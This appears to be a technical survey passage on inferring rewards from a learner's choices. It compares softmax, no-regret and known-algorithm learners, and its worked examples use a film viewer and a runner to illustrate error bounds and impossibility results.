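The weight makes every state the learner has explored contribute about the same amount to the first term, apart from κ. Chance errors in a state shrink as 1/√N, so in a state that accounts for 4% of the rounds they are five times as large as they would be if the learner were always there. The weight for such a state is one fifth, which exactly cancels the difference. If f(N) is of order √N, the total over all states and rounds is of order S√(T log(SmT/ε)), excluding states in which the learner has not yet tried every action.

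The printed proof has a small gap. It fixes the number of visits to a state and then applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, but fixing that number can change the probabilities of the earlier choices. For example, a runner who has been fit on many mornings has probably chosen to run a lot. To close the gap, we can apply the inequality to the first visit, the first two visits, the first three and so on, and allow for a failure at any of these T − 1 points. This gives the same bound.

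A more serious limitation is that Proposition 6 requires the observer to know the total of the true action values in every state. In the one-state case, the observer needs the total of the rewards, which fixes a constant that rarely matters. But the differences between the totals for different states depend on how much better it is to be in one state than another, which the observer cannot infer from the learner's choice probabilities within each state.

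Suppose the observer's totals are wrong, so that the estimated action values are too low by some amount c(s) in each state. To get from action values to rewards, the observer subtracts the expected value of the next state:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b).

Because this model has no discounting, replacing Q*(s, a) by Q*(s, a) − c(s) changes the reward by Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) c(s′) − c(s), which is potential shaping with c as the potential. So without the assumed totals, the averaging strategy recovers the reward only up to potential shaping, even with unlimited data.

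The runner example shows how much the inferred reward depends on the totals. For a Boltzmann-rational runner with the fitness reward and a discount factor of 0.5, the action values add up to 2.74 when the runner is fit and −1.03 when unfit. An observer who knows these totals and has enough data recovers the reward in the middle column below. An observer who assumes the total is zero in each state infers the reward in the last column from the same data.

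| State and action | True reward | Inferred reward if both totals are assumed to be 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit, run | 0.888 | 0.203 |
| Fit, rest | 1.195 | −0.435 |
| Unfit, run | −1.347 | −0.144 |
| Unfit, rest | −0.347 | −0.088 |

The runner really finds running a chore in both states, but the second observer concludes that they enjoy it when fit.

Belomestny and colleagues face the same ambiguity. Of all the rewards that fit the policy, they choose the one with the smallest average square, again weighted by how often each state and action occurs. They present this as a convention for picking one representative, and do not suggest that it is the true reward.

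The averaging strategy also requires the learner to return to the same state many times, which rarely happens if states vary continuously. The observer then has to assume that similar states have similar action values. Belomestny and colleagues fit a neural network to the choices of a settled agent, and prove that the squared error shrinks roughly as N^(−2s/(2s + d)) with N observations, where d is the number of dimensions of the state and s measures how smoothly the action values vary. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case. With two dimensions and s = 1, the squared error shrinks as 1/√N, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a single state.

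### The most informative inverse temperature

Very low and very high values of β both hide the rewards. For two actions, we can work out which value in between reveals most. Let Δ be the gap between the rewards. A settled learner chooses the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). The usual measure of how much one observation tells us about Δ is the Fisher information, which here is

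β² p(1 − p).

With n observed choices between two actions, the standard error of the estimated reward gap Δ is about 1/√(nβ²p(1 − p)), where β is the learner's inverse temperature and p is the probability that it chooses the better action. A higher β makes the same gap affect choices more, which the factor β² captures, but it also makes the choices more predictable, which lowers p(1 − p). For a given gap, the standard error is smallest when βΔ is about 2.4, where the learner chooses the better action about 92% of the time.

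| βΔ | Chance of choosing the better action | Observations needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The last figure is optimistic. In 22,000 observations at βΔ = 10, the learner would choose the worse action once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it would never choose it, and the inferred gap would then be infinite. The observer would need about 66,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing the worse action at least once.

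Vågerö and Sundberg reach the same optimum in their drug trials. To estimate how steeply the response rises with the dose, they place the low and high doses where 8.3% and 91.7% of patients respond. The mathematics is identical: a dose's distance from the middle dose corresponds to β, and the steepness corresponds to Δ. In both cases, the best setting depends on the quantity being estimated. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) reviews ways around this, such as starting from a guess and revising the doses as results come in. An observer who only watches the learner cannot adjust β this way.

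With more than two actions, no single β is best for estimating every reward gap. The ideal β for comparing two options is 2.4 if their rewards differ by 1, and 4.8 if they differ by 0.5. For the film viewer, the estimate of the documentary reward would be most precise at a β of about 2.5. The viewer's actual β is 2, which makes the standard error only 4% higher.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that softmax choices can be far more informative about the reward than perfectly rational ones. Their examples have one state and two actions, and the same action is best under every possible reward. A perfectly rational agent always chooses that action, so its choices reveal nothing about the reward, while a softmax agent's exact choice probabilities reveal the true reward. They also simulated observers watching agents in 20 random ten-state environments. After 30 steps,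 the observers inferred the reward better from softmax choices at the best setting, β = 10, than from perfectly rational choices. This is consistent with the table, because the useful value of β depends on the gaps between action values, which differ between environments.

The observer in all these cases knows how the agent's errors arise. In some simulations, observers who wrongly assumed softmax errors often did worse than if they had ignored the agent's behaviour.

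Hard decisions can be informative even without softmax noise. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, find that to identify a person's preferences exactly, an observer has to see decisions arbitrarily close to the point where the person would switch between options. These decisions are probably the hardest for the person, so giving them easier ones would make their preferences harder to infer.

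### Conjectures 1 and 2

Proposition 5 concerns the largest-gap error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list the other two measures, best-action error and policy-divergence error, as open problems for a softmax learner. Conjecture 1 is that, with one state, some algorithm has a total policy-divergence error of order β√(mT). Conjecture 2 extends this to several states, replacing √m with any polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

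Less remains open than this suggests, because Proposition 5 already implies that, for any fixed reward and β, the averaging strategy drives the averages of all three errors to zero. This follows because the best-action error is at most 2d and the policy-divergence error is at most 2βd, where d is the largest-gap error. When d is small, the earlier limit of β²d²/2 on the policy-divergence error is much tighter. If f(T) is of order √T, then d² shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the total policy-divergence error grows only as a power of log T, far slower than the conjectured √T. Proposition 5 does not prove the conjecture because its bound contains 1/κ, which can be enormous, while the conjectured rate depends only on β, m and T.

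For policy-divergence error with one state, a different argument removes the 1/κ, at least on average over the possible records. This argument uses only standard facts about KL divergence and does not appear in the paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

We can compare the learner with an imaginary one that has followed p* from the start. In any round, the KL divergence between the two learners' choice probabilities is at most 2β times the real learner's largest estimation error. These divergences add up over rounds, so the distributions over whole records of n choices have a KL divergence of at most 2β f(n). Keeping only the counts of each action cannot increase this divergence.

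Now suppose the observed shares have a KL divergence of K from p*. The imaginary learner would produce exactly those shares with probability at most exp(−nK), and there are at most (n + 1)^(m − 1) possible sets of shares. If the real learner's shares were typically far from p*, they would therefore be very unlikely for the imaginary learner, and the two distributions would differ by more than 2β f(n). Working this out gives

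average K ≤ [2β f(n) + (m − 1) log(n + 1)]/n.

For the film viewer after 10,000 evenings, with f(n) = 2√n, the new limit is 0.08 at β = 2 and 0.40 at β = 10. Proposition 5 gives a limit of 1.3 at β = 2 and no useful limit at β = 10. The sum of the new limit over rounds is of order β√T + m(log T)² whenever f(T) is of order √T. For large T, this is within the rate in Conjecture 1, and the averaging strategy achieves it.

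The factor 1/κ disappears because errors in the rewards of rare actions have little effect on the KL divergence. If the viewer has never watched a documentary, the observer can assign documentaries a very low reward. The implied policy then almost never chooses them, and the KL divergence is small as long as the viewer's final policy also seldom chooses them, even though the inferred reward may be far from the true one.

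With several states, Proposition 6 gives an average error that tends to zero for any fixed reward, but its bound again contains 1/κ. The argument above would need changes, because the learner's choices also affect how often it visits each state. Conjecture 2 is therefore still open.

### A limit set by the learner's own errors

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ask whether their bounds are tight. A simple construction, not in their paper, shows that no observer can recover the rewards much more accurately than the learner's own error allows.

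Let f(T) = T^α, with α between 0 and 1. Take two reward functions, R₀ and R₁, that have the same total and whose largest difference is T^(α − 1). A learner that acts on R₀ in every round makes no errors if R₀ is the true reward. If R₁ is the true reward, its error is T^(α − 1) per round, which adds up to T^α after T rounds and stays within the bound in all earlier rounds. So the learner satisfies the model and behaves identically in both cases.

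The observer sees the same record whether the true reward is R₀ or R₁, so the guesses cannot depend on which one is true. In each round, the distances from the guess to R₀ and to R₁ add up to at least T^(α − 1). Over T rounds they add up to at least T^α, so the observer's total largest-gap error is at least T^α/2 for at least one of the two rewards.

For example, let T = 10,000 and α = 1/2. One viewer has rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Another has rewards of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 but always acts as if they were 1, 0.5 and 0. The second viewer's errors add up to 100, which equals the bound of √10,000. An observer who guesses 0.995, 0.5 and 0.005 every evening has a total error of 50 with either viewer, and no observer can guarantee a smaller error for both.

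The learner's part of the bound in Proposition 5 also grows as T^α, so the exponent cannot be improved, although the constants could be. In this example the learner's part adds up to about 2,200, 44 times the lower limit, mostly because of 1/κ.

The same pair of rewards shows that Conjecture 1 needs a restriction. The softmax policies of R₀ and R₁ differ by an amount proportional to β T^(α − 1), so in every round the guessed policy must be at least half that far from one of them. By Pinsker's inequality, KL divergence is at least proportional to the square of the difference in probabilities. Over T rounds, the total policy-divergence error in one of the two cases is therefore at least of order

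β² T × T^(2α − 2) = β² T^(2α − 1).

This lower bound grows as T^(2α − 1), which is faster than √T when α is greater than 3/4. The softmax model allows any α below 1, so the conjectured rate is impossible for slow learners. At α = 0.9, the error must grow at least as fast as T^0.8. For a fixed reward and α above 1/2, the averaging strategy matches the exponent 2α − 1, because d² then shrinks as t^(2α − 2).

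The learner in this construction, unusually, ignores rewards it has seen. Learners in this model see exact rewards, so the second viewer could discover after one thriller that it was worth 0.99 and not 1, but the learning-error bound does not require the viewer to use that information. An observer who knew that the viewer did use it could rule out the second case.

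## Why a learner with vanishing regret hides its other preferences

The averaging strategy works because a softmax learner with a fixed β never stops choosing inferior actions. A no-regret learner may stop choosing them immediately, or never choose them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer of such a learner can find its favourite action but cannot be sure of learning anything else.

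### Two reward functions, one record

The proof of Lemma 1 uses a learner that takes the same action in every round, such as a viewer who watches a thriller every evening. This viewer has no regret under any reward function in which thrillers are at least as good as everything else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues pick two such functions, one that gives each of the m actions a reward of 1/m and another that gives 1 to the chosen action and 0 to the rest. The rewards add up to 1 in both, so knowing the total does not help an observer tell them apart.

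The observer sees the same record in both cases and so has to make the same guesses, as with the two softmax viewers whose rewards differed by 0.01. If D is the distance between the two reward functions, then by the triangle inequality the observer's total error is again at least TD/2 in one of the two cases.

Lemma 1 uses Euclidean distance, so D is √(1 − 1/m), or about 0.82 for three genres. Proposition 2 uses the largest-gap error, for which D is 1 − 1/m, so with three genres the total error is at least T/3 in one of the cases. The printed proof of Proposition 2 reverses the relation between the two distances, but the result follows directly from the triangle inequality.

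The argument doesn't require a viewer who likes every genre equally. A viewer's rewards for thrillers, comedies and documentaries might be 1, 0.5 and 0, or they might be 1, 0 and 0.5. Thrillers are the favourite in both cases, and the rewards add up to 1.5 in both. From a record of thrillers alone, the observer can't tell which of the other two genres the viewer prefers. The largest difference between the two cases in the reward for any genre is 0.5, so the observer's total error is at least T/4 in one of them.

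Proposition 1 makes the same claim about the policy-divergence error. The printed proof has a gap here, because it applies an inequality about probabilities to a lemma about rewards. Two reward functions can be far apart and still have the same softmax policy, for example if they differ by a constant. For the two functions in the proof, we can close the gap by calculating the policies. At β = 2, equal rewards give each genre a probability of 0.333, while rewards of 1, 0 and 0 give 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The safest guess gives thrillers a probability of 0.57, and its KL divergence from each of the two policies is 0.118. No observer can therefore guarantee a total error below 0.118T. (The proposition does need β to be above zero, since at β = 0 every reward function has the same policy.)

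### Copying the learner

The favourite action is much easier to find. Assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the first round, the observer guesses the rewards arbitrarily. In every later round, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to the action the learner took in the previous round and 0 to all others.

An observer who acts on these guesses copies the learner one round late. The first guess adds at most 1 to the observer's best-action error, and the rest add exactly the regret the learner incurred in rounds 1 to T − 1. The total error is therefore at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) here bounds the learner's regret (Proposition 3). For example, if a viewer watches 20 comedies and 10 documentaries before settling on thrillers and has a regret of 20, the observer's error is at most 21.

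Copying is a poor strategy if the learner follows a softmax policy, because at β = 2 the observer would keep losing about 0.21 per evening, as the viewer does. An observer who doesn't know which model applies can instead guess that the most frequent action so far is the best. A softmax learner's best action eventually becomes its most frequent one. A no-regret learner has chosen its most frequent action in at least t/m of the first t rounds, so that action's gap is at most m f(t)/t, which tends to zero.

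Corollary 1 extends Proposition 3 to several states. The observer copies the learner's last action in the same state, and the stated bound is S + f(T), where S is the number of states. The bound needs an extra condition, because the error is the reward lost by following the guesses from the start of the episode, and one bad guess can have lasting consequences.

Suppose a learner boards one of two ferries, neither of which returns. One goes to an island where each day gives a reward of 1, and the other to an island where each day gives 0. A learner that happens to board the first ferry has no regret. The observer must make its first guess before seeing the learner's choice, and following a wrong guess loses 99 in reward over a 100-day episode. The stated bound is only 3, one for each state. The bound holds if we score each guess in the state the learner has reached, provided that a wrong action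 loses at most 1 in total future reward and the loss is the same whenever the learner takes that action.

### Would a real learner behave like this?

A viewer who watches only thrillers is hardly learning, and would lose out every evening if comedies were the best genre. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, mention strategies of this kind, which have zero regret on some problems "just by chance". The definition used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues counts this viewer as a no-regret learner when thrillers are the best genre, because it considers only regret under the true reward function. Researchers more often call an algorithm no-regret only if it does well whatever the rewards are.

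The stricter definition rules out the constant viewer, but the impossibility result still holds. Since learners in this model see exact rewards, a learner can sensibly try every option once and then stick with the best. Our viewer would watch a thriller, a comedy and a documentary, then thrillers for ever, with a total regret of 1.5. The viewer would do the same if the rewards were instead 1, 0 and 0.5. This learner has low regret under every reward function, but the observer still learns only its favourite genre.

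When rewards are noisy, a learner needs to try each option more than once. Guo and colleagues give the example of an explore-then-commit learner, which chooses at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the action with the best average. Over 1,000 evenings, the viewer would choose genres at random for 100 and watch the apparent favourite for the other 900. The regret is of order T^(2/3) whatever the rewards are. The choices on the random evenings contain no information about the rewards, and the other 900 reveal only which genre came out ahead. The viewer has sampled each genre about 33 times and has a fair idea of all three rewards, but an observer can't recover those estimates from the choices. Guo and colleagues conclude that an observer can estimate rewards only if the learner's behaviour changes with the size of the gaps between them.

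Better learners exist. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) shows that for two actions with Gaussian rewards, separating exploration from exploitation is always suboptimal, even when the learner knows the gap. We could therefore impose a stricter requirement, that under any rewards the number of times the learner tries inferior actions grows more slowly than every power of T. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) proves in a few lines the classic result that, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, such a learner must in the long run try an action with gap Δ at least about 2σ² log T/Δ² times. If σ = 0.5, that is about 14 comedies and 3 or 4 documentaries in 1,000 evenings.

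This minimum depends on the gaps, but it applies only in the long run. In one simulation with six actions, the regret of a standard algorithm stayed below the corresponding limit except at extremely long horizons. A learner can also explore more than the minimum, on a schedule that ignores the gaps. Suppose the viewer samples the genres in rotation on about (log T)² preset evenings, and otherwise watches whichever genre has the best average so far. This strategy satisfies the stricter requirement. But thrillers have a fixed chance of leading from the first samples onwards, and then the record is the same for many different gaps, so the observer's average error doesn't tend to zero.

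Knowing that the number of tries is of order log T/Δ² is also not enough to recover the gap Δ. Guo and colleagues consider an observer who inverts this relation to estimate each gap as a constant times √(log T/n), where n is the number of tries. The error does not shrink as T grows, because the true constant varies from action to action.

A limit on regret constrains a well-informed learner even less. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, compare such limits to giving a tortoise and a hare an hour to cover a mile. The tortoise has to hurry, but the hare has time to run in circles. A viewer who already knows their tastes and has a regret limit of 100 over 10,000 evenings could watch 100 documentaries or 200 comedies for no reason, and an observer who took those choices for careful exploration would be wrong.

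### A limit that applies to every learner

Guo and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies even if the observer knows the learner's algorithm and the reward of the best action. Each action pays either 0 or 1, with an average between 1/4 and 3/4. If the learner tries an inferior action n times on average, with n at least 1, no observer can guarantee an expected error in that action's reward below

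1/(16√n).

Suppose a viewer enjoys 50% of comedies and watches 100 of them, while an otherwise identical viewer enjoys 53%. Their choices can differ only because of what they experience while watching comedies, and 100 comedies are too few to tell 50% from 53% reliably. In the proof, the probability of any set of records differs by at most 1/2 between the two viewers. Any estimate of average enjoyment must therefore have an expected error of at least a quarter of the difference between their averages, or about 0.008, for at least one of the viewers. The stated bound, 1/160, is slightly lower.

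The same bound applies to an observer who sees the rewards as well as the actions, so it measures how little the learner itself has found out, not how much of its knowledge its behaviour conceals. For the explore-then-commit viewer with 33 tries of each genre, the bound is only 0.011, but an observer who sees only the choices can't estimate the gaps at all. Lemma 1 describes this concealment and holds even without noise.

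Halving the bound takes four times as many tries. How many more rounds this requires depends on how quickly the learner abandons inferior actions.

| Learner | Tries of an inferior action, and regret | Rounds needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | None | No number is enough |
| Explores logarithmically | Of order log T | T⁴ |
| Explores much more | Of order √T | 16T |
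| Softmax with fixed β | Proportional to T | 4T |

Suppose a viewer watches about 10 log T comedies in T evenings, which is 69 in the first 1,000. The error bound halves only after 276 comedies, which would take the viewer 1,000⁴ evenings, or about 2.7 billion years. Petriconi and colleagues point out that the error shrinks as a power of T only if the learner explores far more than it needs to for its own purposes.

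This exploration reduces the learner's reward. With two actions, regret is the gap Δ between their average rewards times the number of times the learner tries the worse one, so Guo and colleagues' bound becomes (1/16)√(Δ/regret). In practice, accurate estimates require more regret than the bound suggests. Even an observer who saw every reward would need the viewer to watch about 2,500 comedies to estimate their average value with a standard error of 0.01. If thrillers were better by 0.25 on average, watching those comedies would add 625 to the viewer's regret.

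Bubeck and colleagues find a related trade-off for the learner itself when it must recommend one action at the end. If its regret is logarithmic, the expected loss of its recommendation may shrink only as a power of the number of rounds. Trying all actions equally often makes that loss shrink exponentially.

### From softmax choice to constant choice

As β increases, softmax learners behave more like no-regret learners, so the positive result for the former approaches the impossibility result for the latter. The table shows the choices to expect over 1,000 evenings from a settled viewer with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

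| β | Evenings without a thriller | Regret | Chance of watching only thrillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 335 | 212 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 96% |

At β = 20, the viewer almost certainly produces the record used in the proof of Lemma 1, and so does a viewer who prefers documentaries to comedies, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. If β is fixed, the observer can in principle wait for more mistakes, but the wait grows exponentially with β.

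A softmax learner must raise β over time to become a no-regret learner, but doing so can permanently hide a preference. Suppose the viewer already knows their tastes and sets β to 2 log t on evening t. The probability of a comedy is then close to 1/t, so the expected number of comedies is about six in the first 1,000 evenings and grows like log T over T evenings. The probability of a documentary is close to 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, and the viewer would watch fewer than one documentary on average, however long they lived. An observer who knew the schedule could eventually work out the value of comedies, but even an endless record might contain no documentaries and so would not determine their value.

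### Changing what the learner faces

The impossibility proof assumes that the rewards stay fixed and that the observer only watches. If conditions vary in a known way, low regret can help the observer. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) studies bidders in auctions, where an analyst may know what each alternative bid would have won and cost, and finds that the smaller a bidder's regret, the fewer valuations are consistent with their bids. Similarly, suppose a shopper buys an item whenever it costs 6 or less and refuses whenever it costs 7 or more. If the shopper makes no mistakes, the item is worth between 6 and 7 to them. If they might be making large mistakes, the range is wider.

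An observer who can pay the learner can create such variation. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this reveals the reward gaps of any no-regret learner. The observer repeatedly lowers the payment for actions the learner chooses and raises it for the others. On average, the payments approach values that make all actions equally attractive. For our viewer, these are 0.5 for a thriller, 1 for a comedy and 1.5 for a documentary, so that reward plus payment is 1.5 for every genre. The differences between the payments give the reward gaps.

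The constant viewer is not a counterexample here, because their regret would grow in proportion to time if they kept watching thrillers after other genres had become more rewarding. The method requires the learner to have low regret even when payments change, which is more than Lemma 1 assumes. If the regret is of order √T, halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, whereas someone who only watches a learner with logarithmic exploration would have to go from T rounds to about T⁴.

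Interaction without payments may not be enough. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study an observer who plays a repeated game against the learner. Even if the observer knows that the learner has one of two reward functions, every strategy fails against some no-regret learner. In one of the two cases, the observer earns less than they could have by committing to the best fixed strategy, and the gap grows in proportion to T. The observer can do better if they know something about the learning rule. For example, if the learner adjusts its policy by a known type of gradient step with known step sizes, the observer can estimate the learner's rewards from how the policy changes.

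## Recovering rewards when the learning rule is known

The impossibility result for no-regret learners leaves the learning rule unspecified. An observer who knows the rule can infer which rewards would have made the learner change its behaviour when it did. For several common rules, these rewards are nearly unique.

### Reading a gap from the moment an action is dropped

Guo and colleagues begin with *successive elimination*, a standard bandit algorithm. The learner tries all the remaining actions in turn and keeps an average of the rewards from each. After n tries of each action, it drops any action whose average is at least 2C below the highest average. Here

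C = √(2 log T / n)

is the *confidence width*, an allowance for bad luck that shrinks as evidence accumulates, and T is the total number of rounds.

The learner drops an action once the difference between the two averages reaches 2C. One try earlier, the difference was still less than 2C. A single try changes the difference and 2C only slightly, so the difference must be very close to 2C when the learner drops the action. The observer can calculate C from the number of tries, and so can estimate the gap without seeing any rewards.

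Suppose the film viewer plans for 10,000 evenings, and their enjoyment varies from film to film around an average of 1 for thrillers, 0.5 for comedies and 0 for documentaries. They watch the three genres in rotation and drop documentaries after watching 66 of each. They then alternate between thrillers and comedies until they have watched 340 of each, and watch only thrillers from evening 747 onwards.

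| Genre dropped | Tries | Confidence width | Estimated gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 66 | 0.528 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Comedy | 340 | 0.233 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

If enjoyment has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated gap for comedies has a standard error of about 0.04. An observer who had seen how much the viewer enjoyed every film would estimate the gap about as accurately. The viewer's own estimate of the gap determines when they drop comedies, so the timing reveals that estimate.

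An observer who doesn't know the constants in the confidence width can still recover the gaps up to a common scale. In this example, the ratio of the two estimated gaps is √(340/66), or about 2.3, whatever the constants are. Guo and colleagues point out that this is enough to say, for example, that one action is twice as far from the best as another. Estimating gaps from the number of tries failed earlier because the constant could vary from action to action, but a known elimination rule makes it the same for all actions.

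### Learners that keep returning to inferior actions

In each round of the *upper confidence bound* algorithm, or UCB, the learner adds a confidence width to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest sum. The width is larger for actions it has tried less often, so the learner keeps returning to every action from time to time.

Comedies have the higher sum when the viewer watches their last comedy, and thrillers have the higher sum when the viewer next watches a thriller, so the two sums must be almost equal around that time. The difference between the averages is therefore close to the difference between the widths. Suppose a viewer who chooses only between thrillers and comedies watches their 62nd and last comedy after 9,800 thrillers. The widths are 0.545 for comedies and 0.043 for thrillers, so the estimated gap is 0.50.

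For both algorithms, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error in an action's estimated reward is at most of order

√(log(n√K) / n),

where n is now the expected number of tries of that action and K is the number of actions. The observer has to know the reward of the best action, or else settle for estimating gaps. The record must also be long enough for the best action to stand out, which for the three-genre viewer means about 2,500 evenings. Apart from the logarithm, the result matches the lower bound that holds for every learner, so no other method could do much better. With two actions, this means an error of order √(Δ/regret), where Δ is the gap.

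Guo and colleagues tested this in simulations by widening the confidence intervals, so that regret grew as T^0.15 or T^0.25 instead of log T. With two actions worth 1 and 0.5 on average, the UCB learner that explored more had higher regret, and the observer's estimates were more accurate. The squared error halved each time regret doubled, and the errors for the two learners fell on the same line when plotted against regret. In a test with four actions, the worst actions were the hardest to estimate because the learner tried them least.

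Guo and colleagues also simulated a more practical problem, the search for the best way to charge a battery. Engineers often use a bandit algorithm to decide which charging protocol to test next, and someone who has only the list of tests might want to know how good the rejected protocols were without repeating the experiment. The simulation used battery lifetimes based partly on real experiments and partly on a physical model. With 20 protocols, the estimated lifetimes became more accurate as the search went on. With four protocols, they compared a high-temperature setting, where lifetimes varied by a factor of two, with a low-temperature setting, where lifetimes varied by only about 7%. The estimate for one typical protocol was more accurate at the low temperature, because its lifetime was closer to the best and the algorithm tested it more often.

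The observer knew the algorithm in all these tests. That is a reasonable assumption when the learner is software, but less so when it is a person. People also seem to randomise their choices, which neither algorithm does. Guo and colleagues left randomised learners as an open problem, and Petriconi and colleagues later took it up by inferring the learner's own estimates of the gaps.

### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

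Successive elimination and UCB are both no-regret algorithms, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues could choose any no-regret learner for their impossibility proof. They chose one that watches thrillers every evening whether the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 or 1, 0 and 0.5. An elimination learner would typically drop comedies after about 295 tries in the first case and about 74 in the second.

Knowing the learning rule would not help with the explore-then-commit learner, because when it stops taking inferior actions does not depend on the reward gaps.

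### Actions that share features

Successive elimination tries each action separately, which is impractical for a catalogue of thousands of films. A viewer who enjoys one tense film will probably enjoy other tense films, so a sensible learner would generalise from one film to similar ones. In a *linear bandit*, each action has d numerical features, such as how tense or how funny a film is, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The observer tries to infer the d weights.

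Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, do this for a learner that uses *phased elimination*. In each phase, the learner tries a selection of the remaining actions, estimates the weights from the rewards, and drops every action whose estimated reward is too far below the best. The threshold halves after each phase, so a film that survives a threshold of 0.1 but fails at 0.05 must have a reward roughly 0.05 to 0.1 below the best.

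The observer assigns the same reward, slightly below the best, to every action dropped in the last phase, because these actions' rewards lie in the narrowest band. The observer then picks d of these actions with clearly different features, which gives d equations for the d weights. If their features were nearly identical, small errors in the assigned rewards would become large errors in the weights.

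The method works only if the learner has suitable actions, a condition Guha and colleagues describe with a number ω > 1. This number is larger when the learner has more varied actions that are almost as good as the best. The relative error in the weights is of order T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)). If ω = 2, this is T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. For very large ω, the rate approaches 1/√T, which matches their lower bound. The observer must know the algorithm and its settings, which actions remain in each phase, and the best action and its reward. Without knowing the best action's reward, the observer can estimate the rewards only up to a constant.

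In simulations with 4,000 actions and six to eight features, the error fell roughly as T^(−0.41) to T^(−0.49). With eight features, the observer's estimates were closer to the true weights than the learner's own estimates from its last phase. In one set of actions, the observer's relative error was 0.28 and the learner's was 1.14. The observer had the advantage of being told the best reward, and the learner's last estimate used only data from that phase.

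Guha and colleagues also used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset to construct realistic features and tastes, then simulated a phased-elimination learner for each of ten users. The inferred weights had an average relative error of 0.29 with two features and 0.50 with eight. The method can handle realistic features, but in this experiment the algorithm made the choices, not the users.

Without the learning rule, an observer can still partly recover the reward if the options keep changing. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, study learners who face a new set of options in every round. The observer discards the early choices, treats the later ones as mostly correct, and looks for weights that reproduce them. In their theory, the average reward lost by choosing with these weights shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N rounds. They assume that in every later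 round the learner's probability of choosing wrongly is below one half. They argue that low regret ensures this, but low regret limits only the average number of mistakes, so a learner could still choose wrongly in a few predictable rounds.

In simulations with 50 features, 200 actions and 10,000 rounds, the weights estimated from all the data were less accurate than the learner's own. Discarding the right amount of data made the estimates about as accurate as the learner's, but only after both sets of weights were rescaled to the same length. Doubling every weight leaves the best option unchanged in every round, so this method cannot recover the scale of the rewards.

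### Two successive policies

With several states, a learner's reward also affects how it values future states. Jacq and colleagues assume the learner uses soft policy iteration. Their α, the weight on the entropy bonus, is 1/β in the notation used so far.

Let π₁ be the current policy, Q₁ its soft action values and π₂ the next policy. The soft action values satisfy

Q₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Σ_b π₁(b | s′) [Q₁(s′, b) − α log π₁(b | s′)],

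where the last term is the entropy bonus. The new policy is

π₂(a | s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q₁(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + α log Z(s). We can put this into the first equation in place of Q₁, both for the current state and for the next one. Solving for the reward gives

R(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′)) + α log Z(s) − αγ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) log Z(s′).

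The KL divergence appears because the formula averages log π₁ − log π₂ over the actions of the old policy. The last two terms contain the unknown Z, but together they are a potential-shaping term. Dropping them leaves a reward that the observer can calculate and that has the same optimal policy as the true one:

α log π₂(a | s) + αγ × the expected KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) at the next state.

The runner with the enjoyment reward, β = 2 and γ = 0.5 (so α = 0.5) starts by running on half of all mornings. After one step of soft policy iteration, they run on 78.2% of fit mornings and 47.2% of unfit ones. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.191 in the fit state and 0.002 in the unfit state. The inferred reward for running when fit is therefore 0.5 × log 0.782 + 0.25 × 0.191, or about −0.076.

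| State and action | First policy | Second policy | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, run | 0.5 | 0.782 | −0.076 |
| Fit, rest | 0.5 | 0.218 | −0.760 |
| Unfit, run | 0.5 | 0.472 | −0.328 |
| Unfit, rest | 0.5 | 0.528 | −0.319 |

An agent that optimises the inferred reward ends up running on 80% of fit mornings and 50% of unfit ones, as the runner eventually will. So after seeing one improvement, the observer can predict the runner's final policy. But the observer cannot tell whether the runner enjoys running or only wants to be fit, because a runner with the fitness reward would make the same first improvement.

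The observer must know both policies exactly, as well as γ and the transition probabilities. α matters less because it multiplies the whole formula, so a wrong value only changes the scale of the inferred reward. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, Jacq and colleagues can remove the shaping term by looking for a state-only reward that fits, which leaves only a constant undetermined.

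In practice, the observer sees actions and must estimate the policies from them. Each improvement then gives a slightly different reward, with its own shaping term. Jacq and colleagues therefore fit one reward to all the improvements, with a separate shaping term for each.

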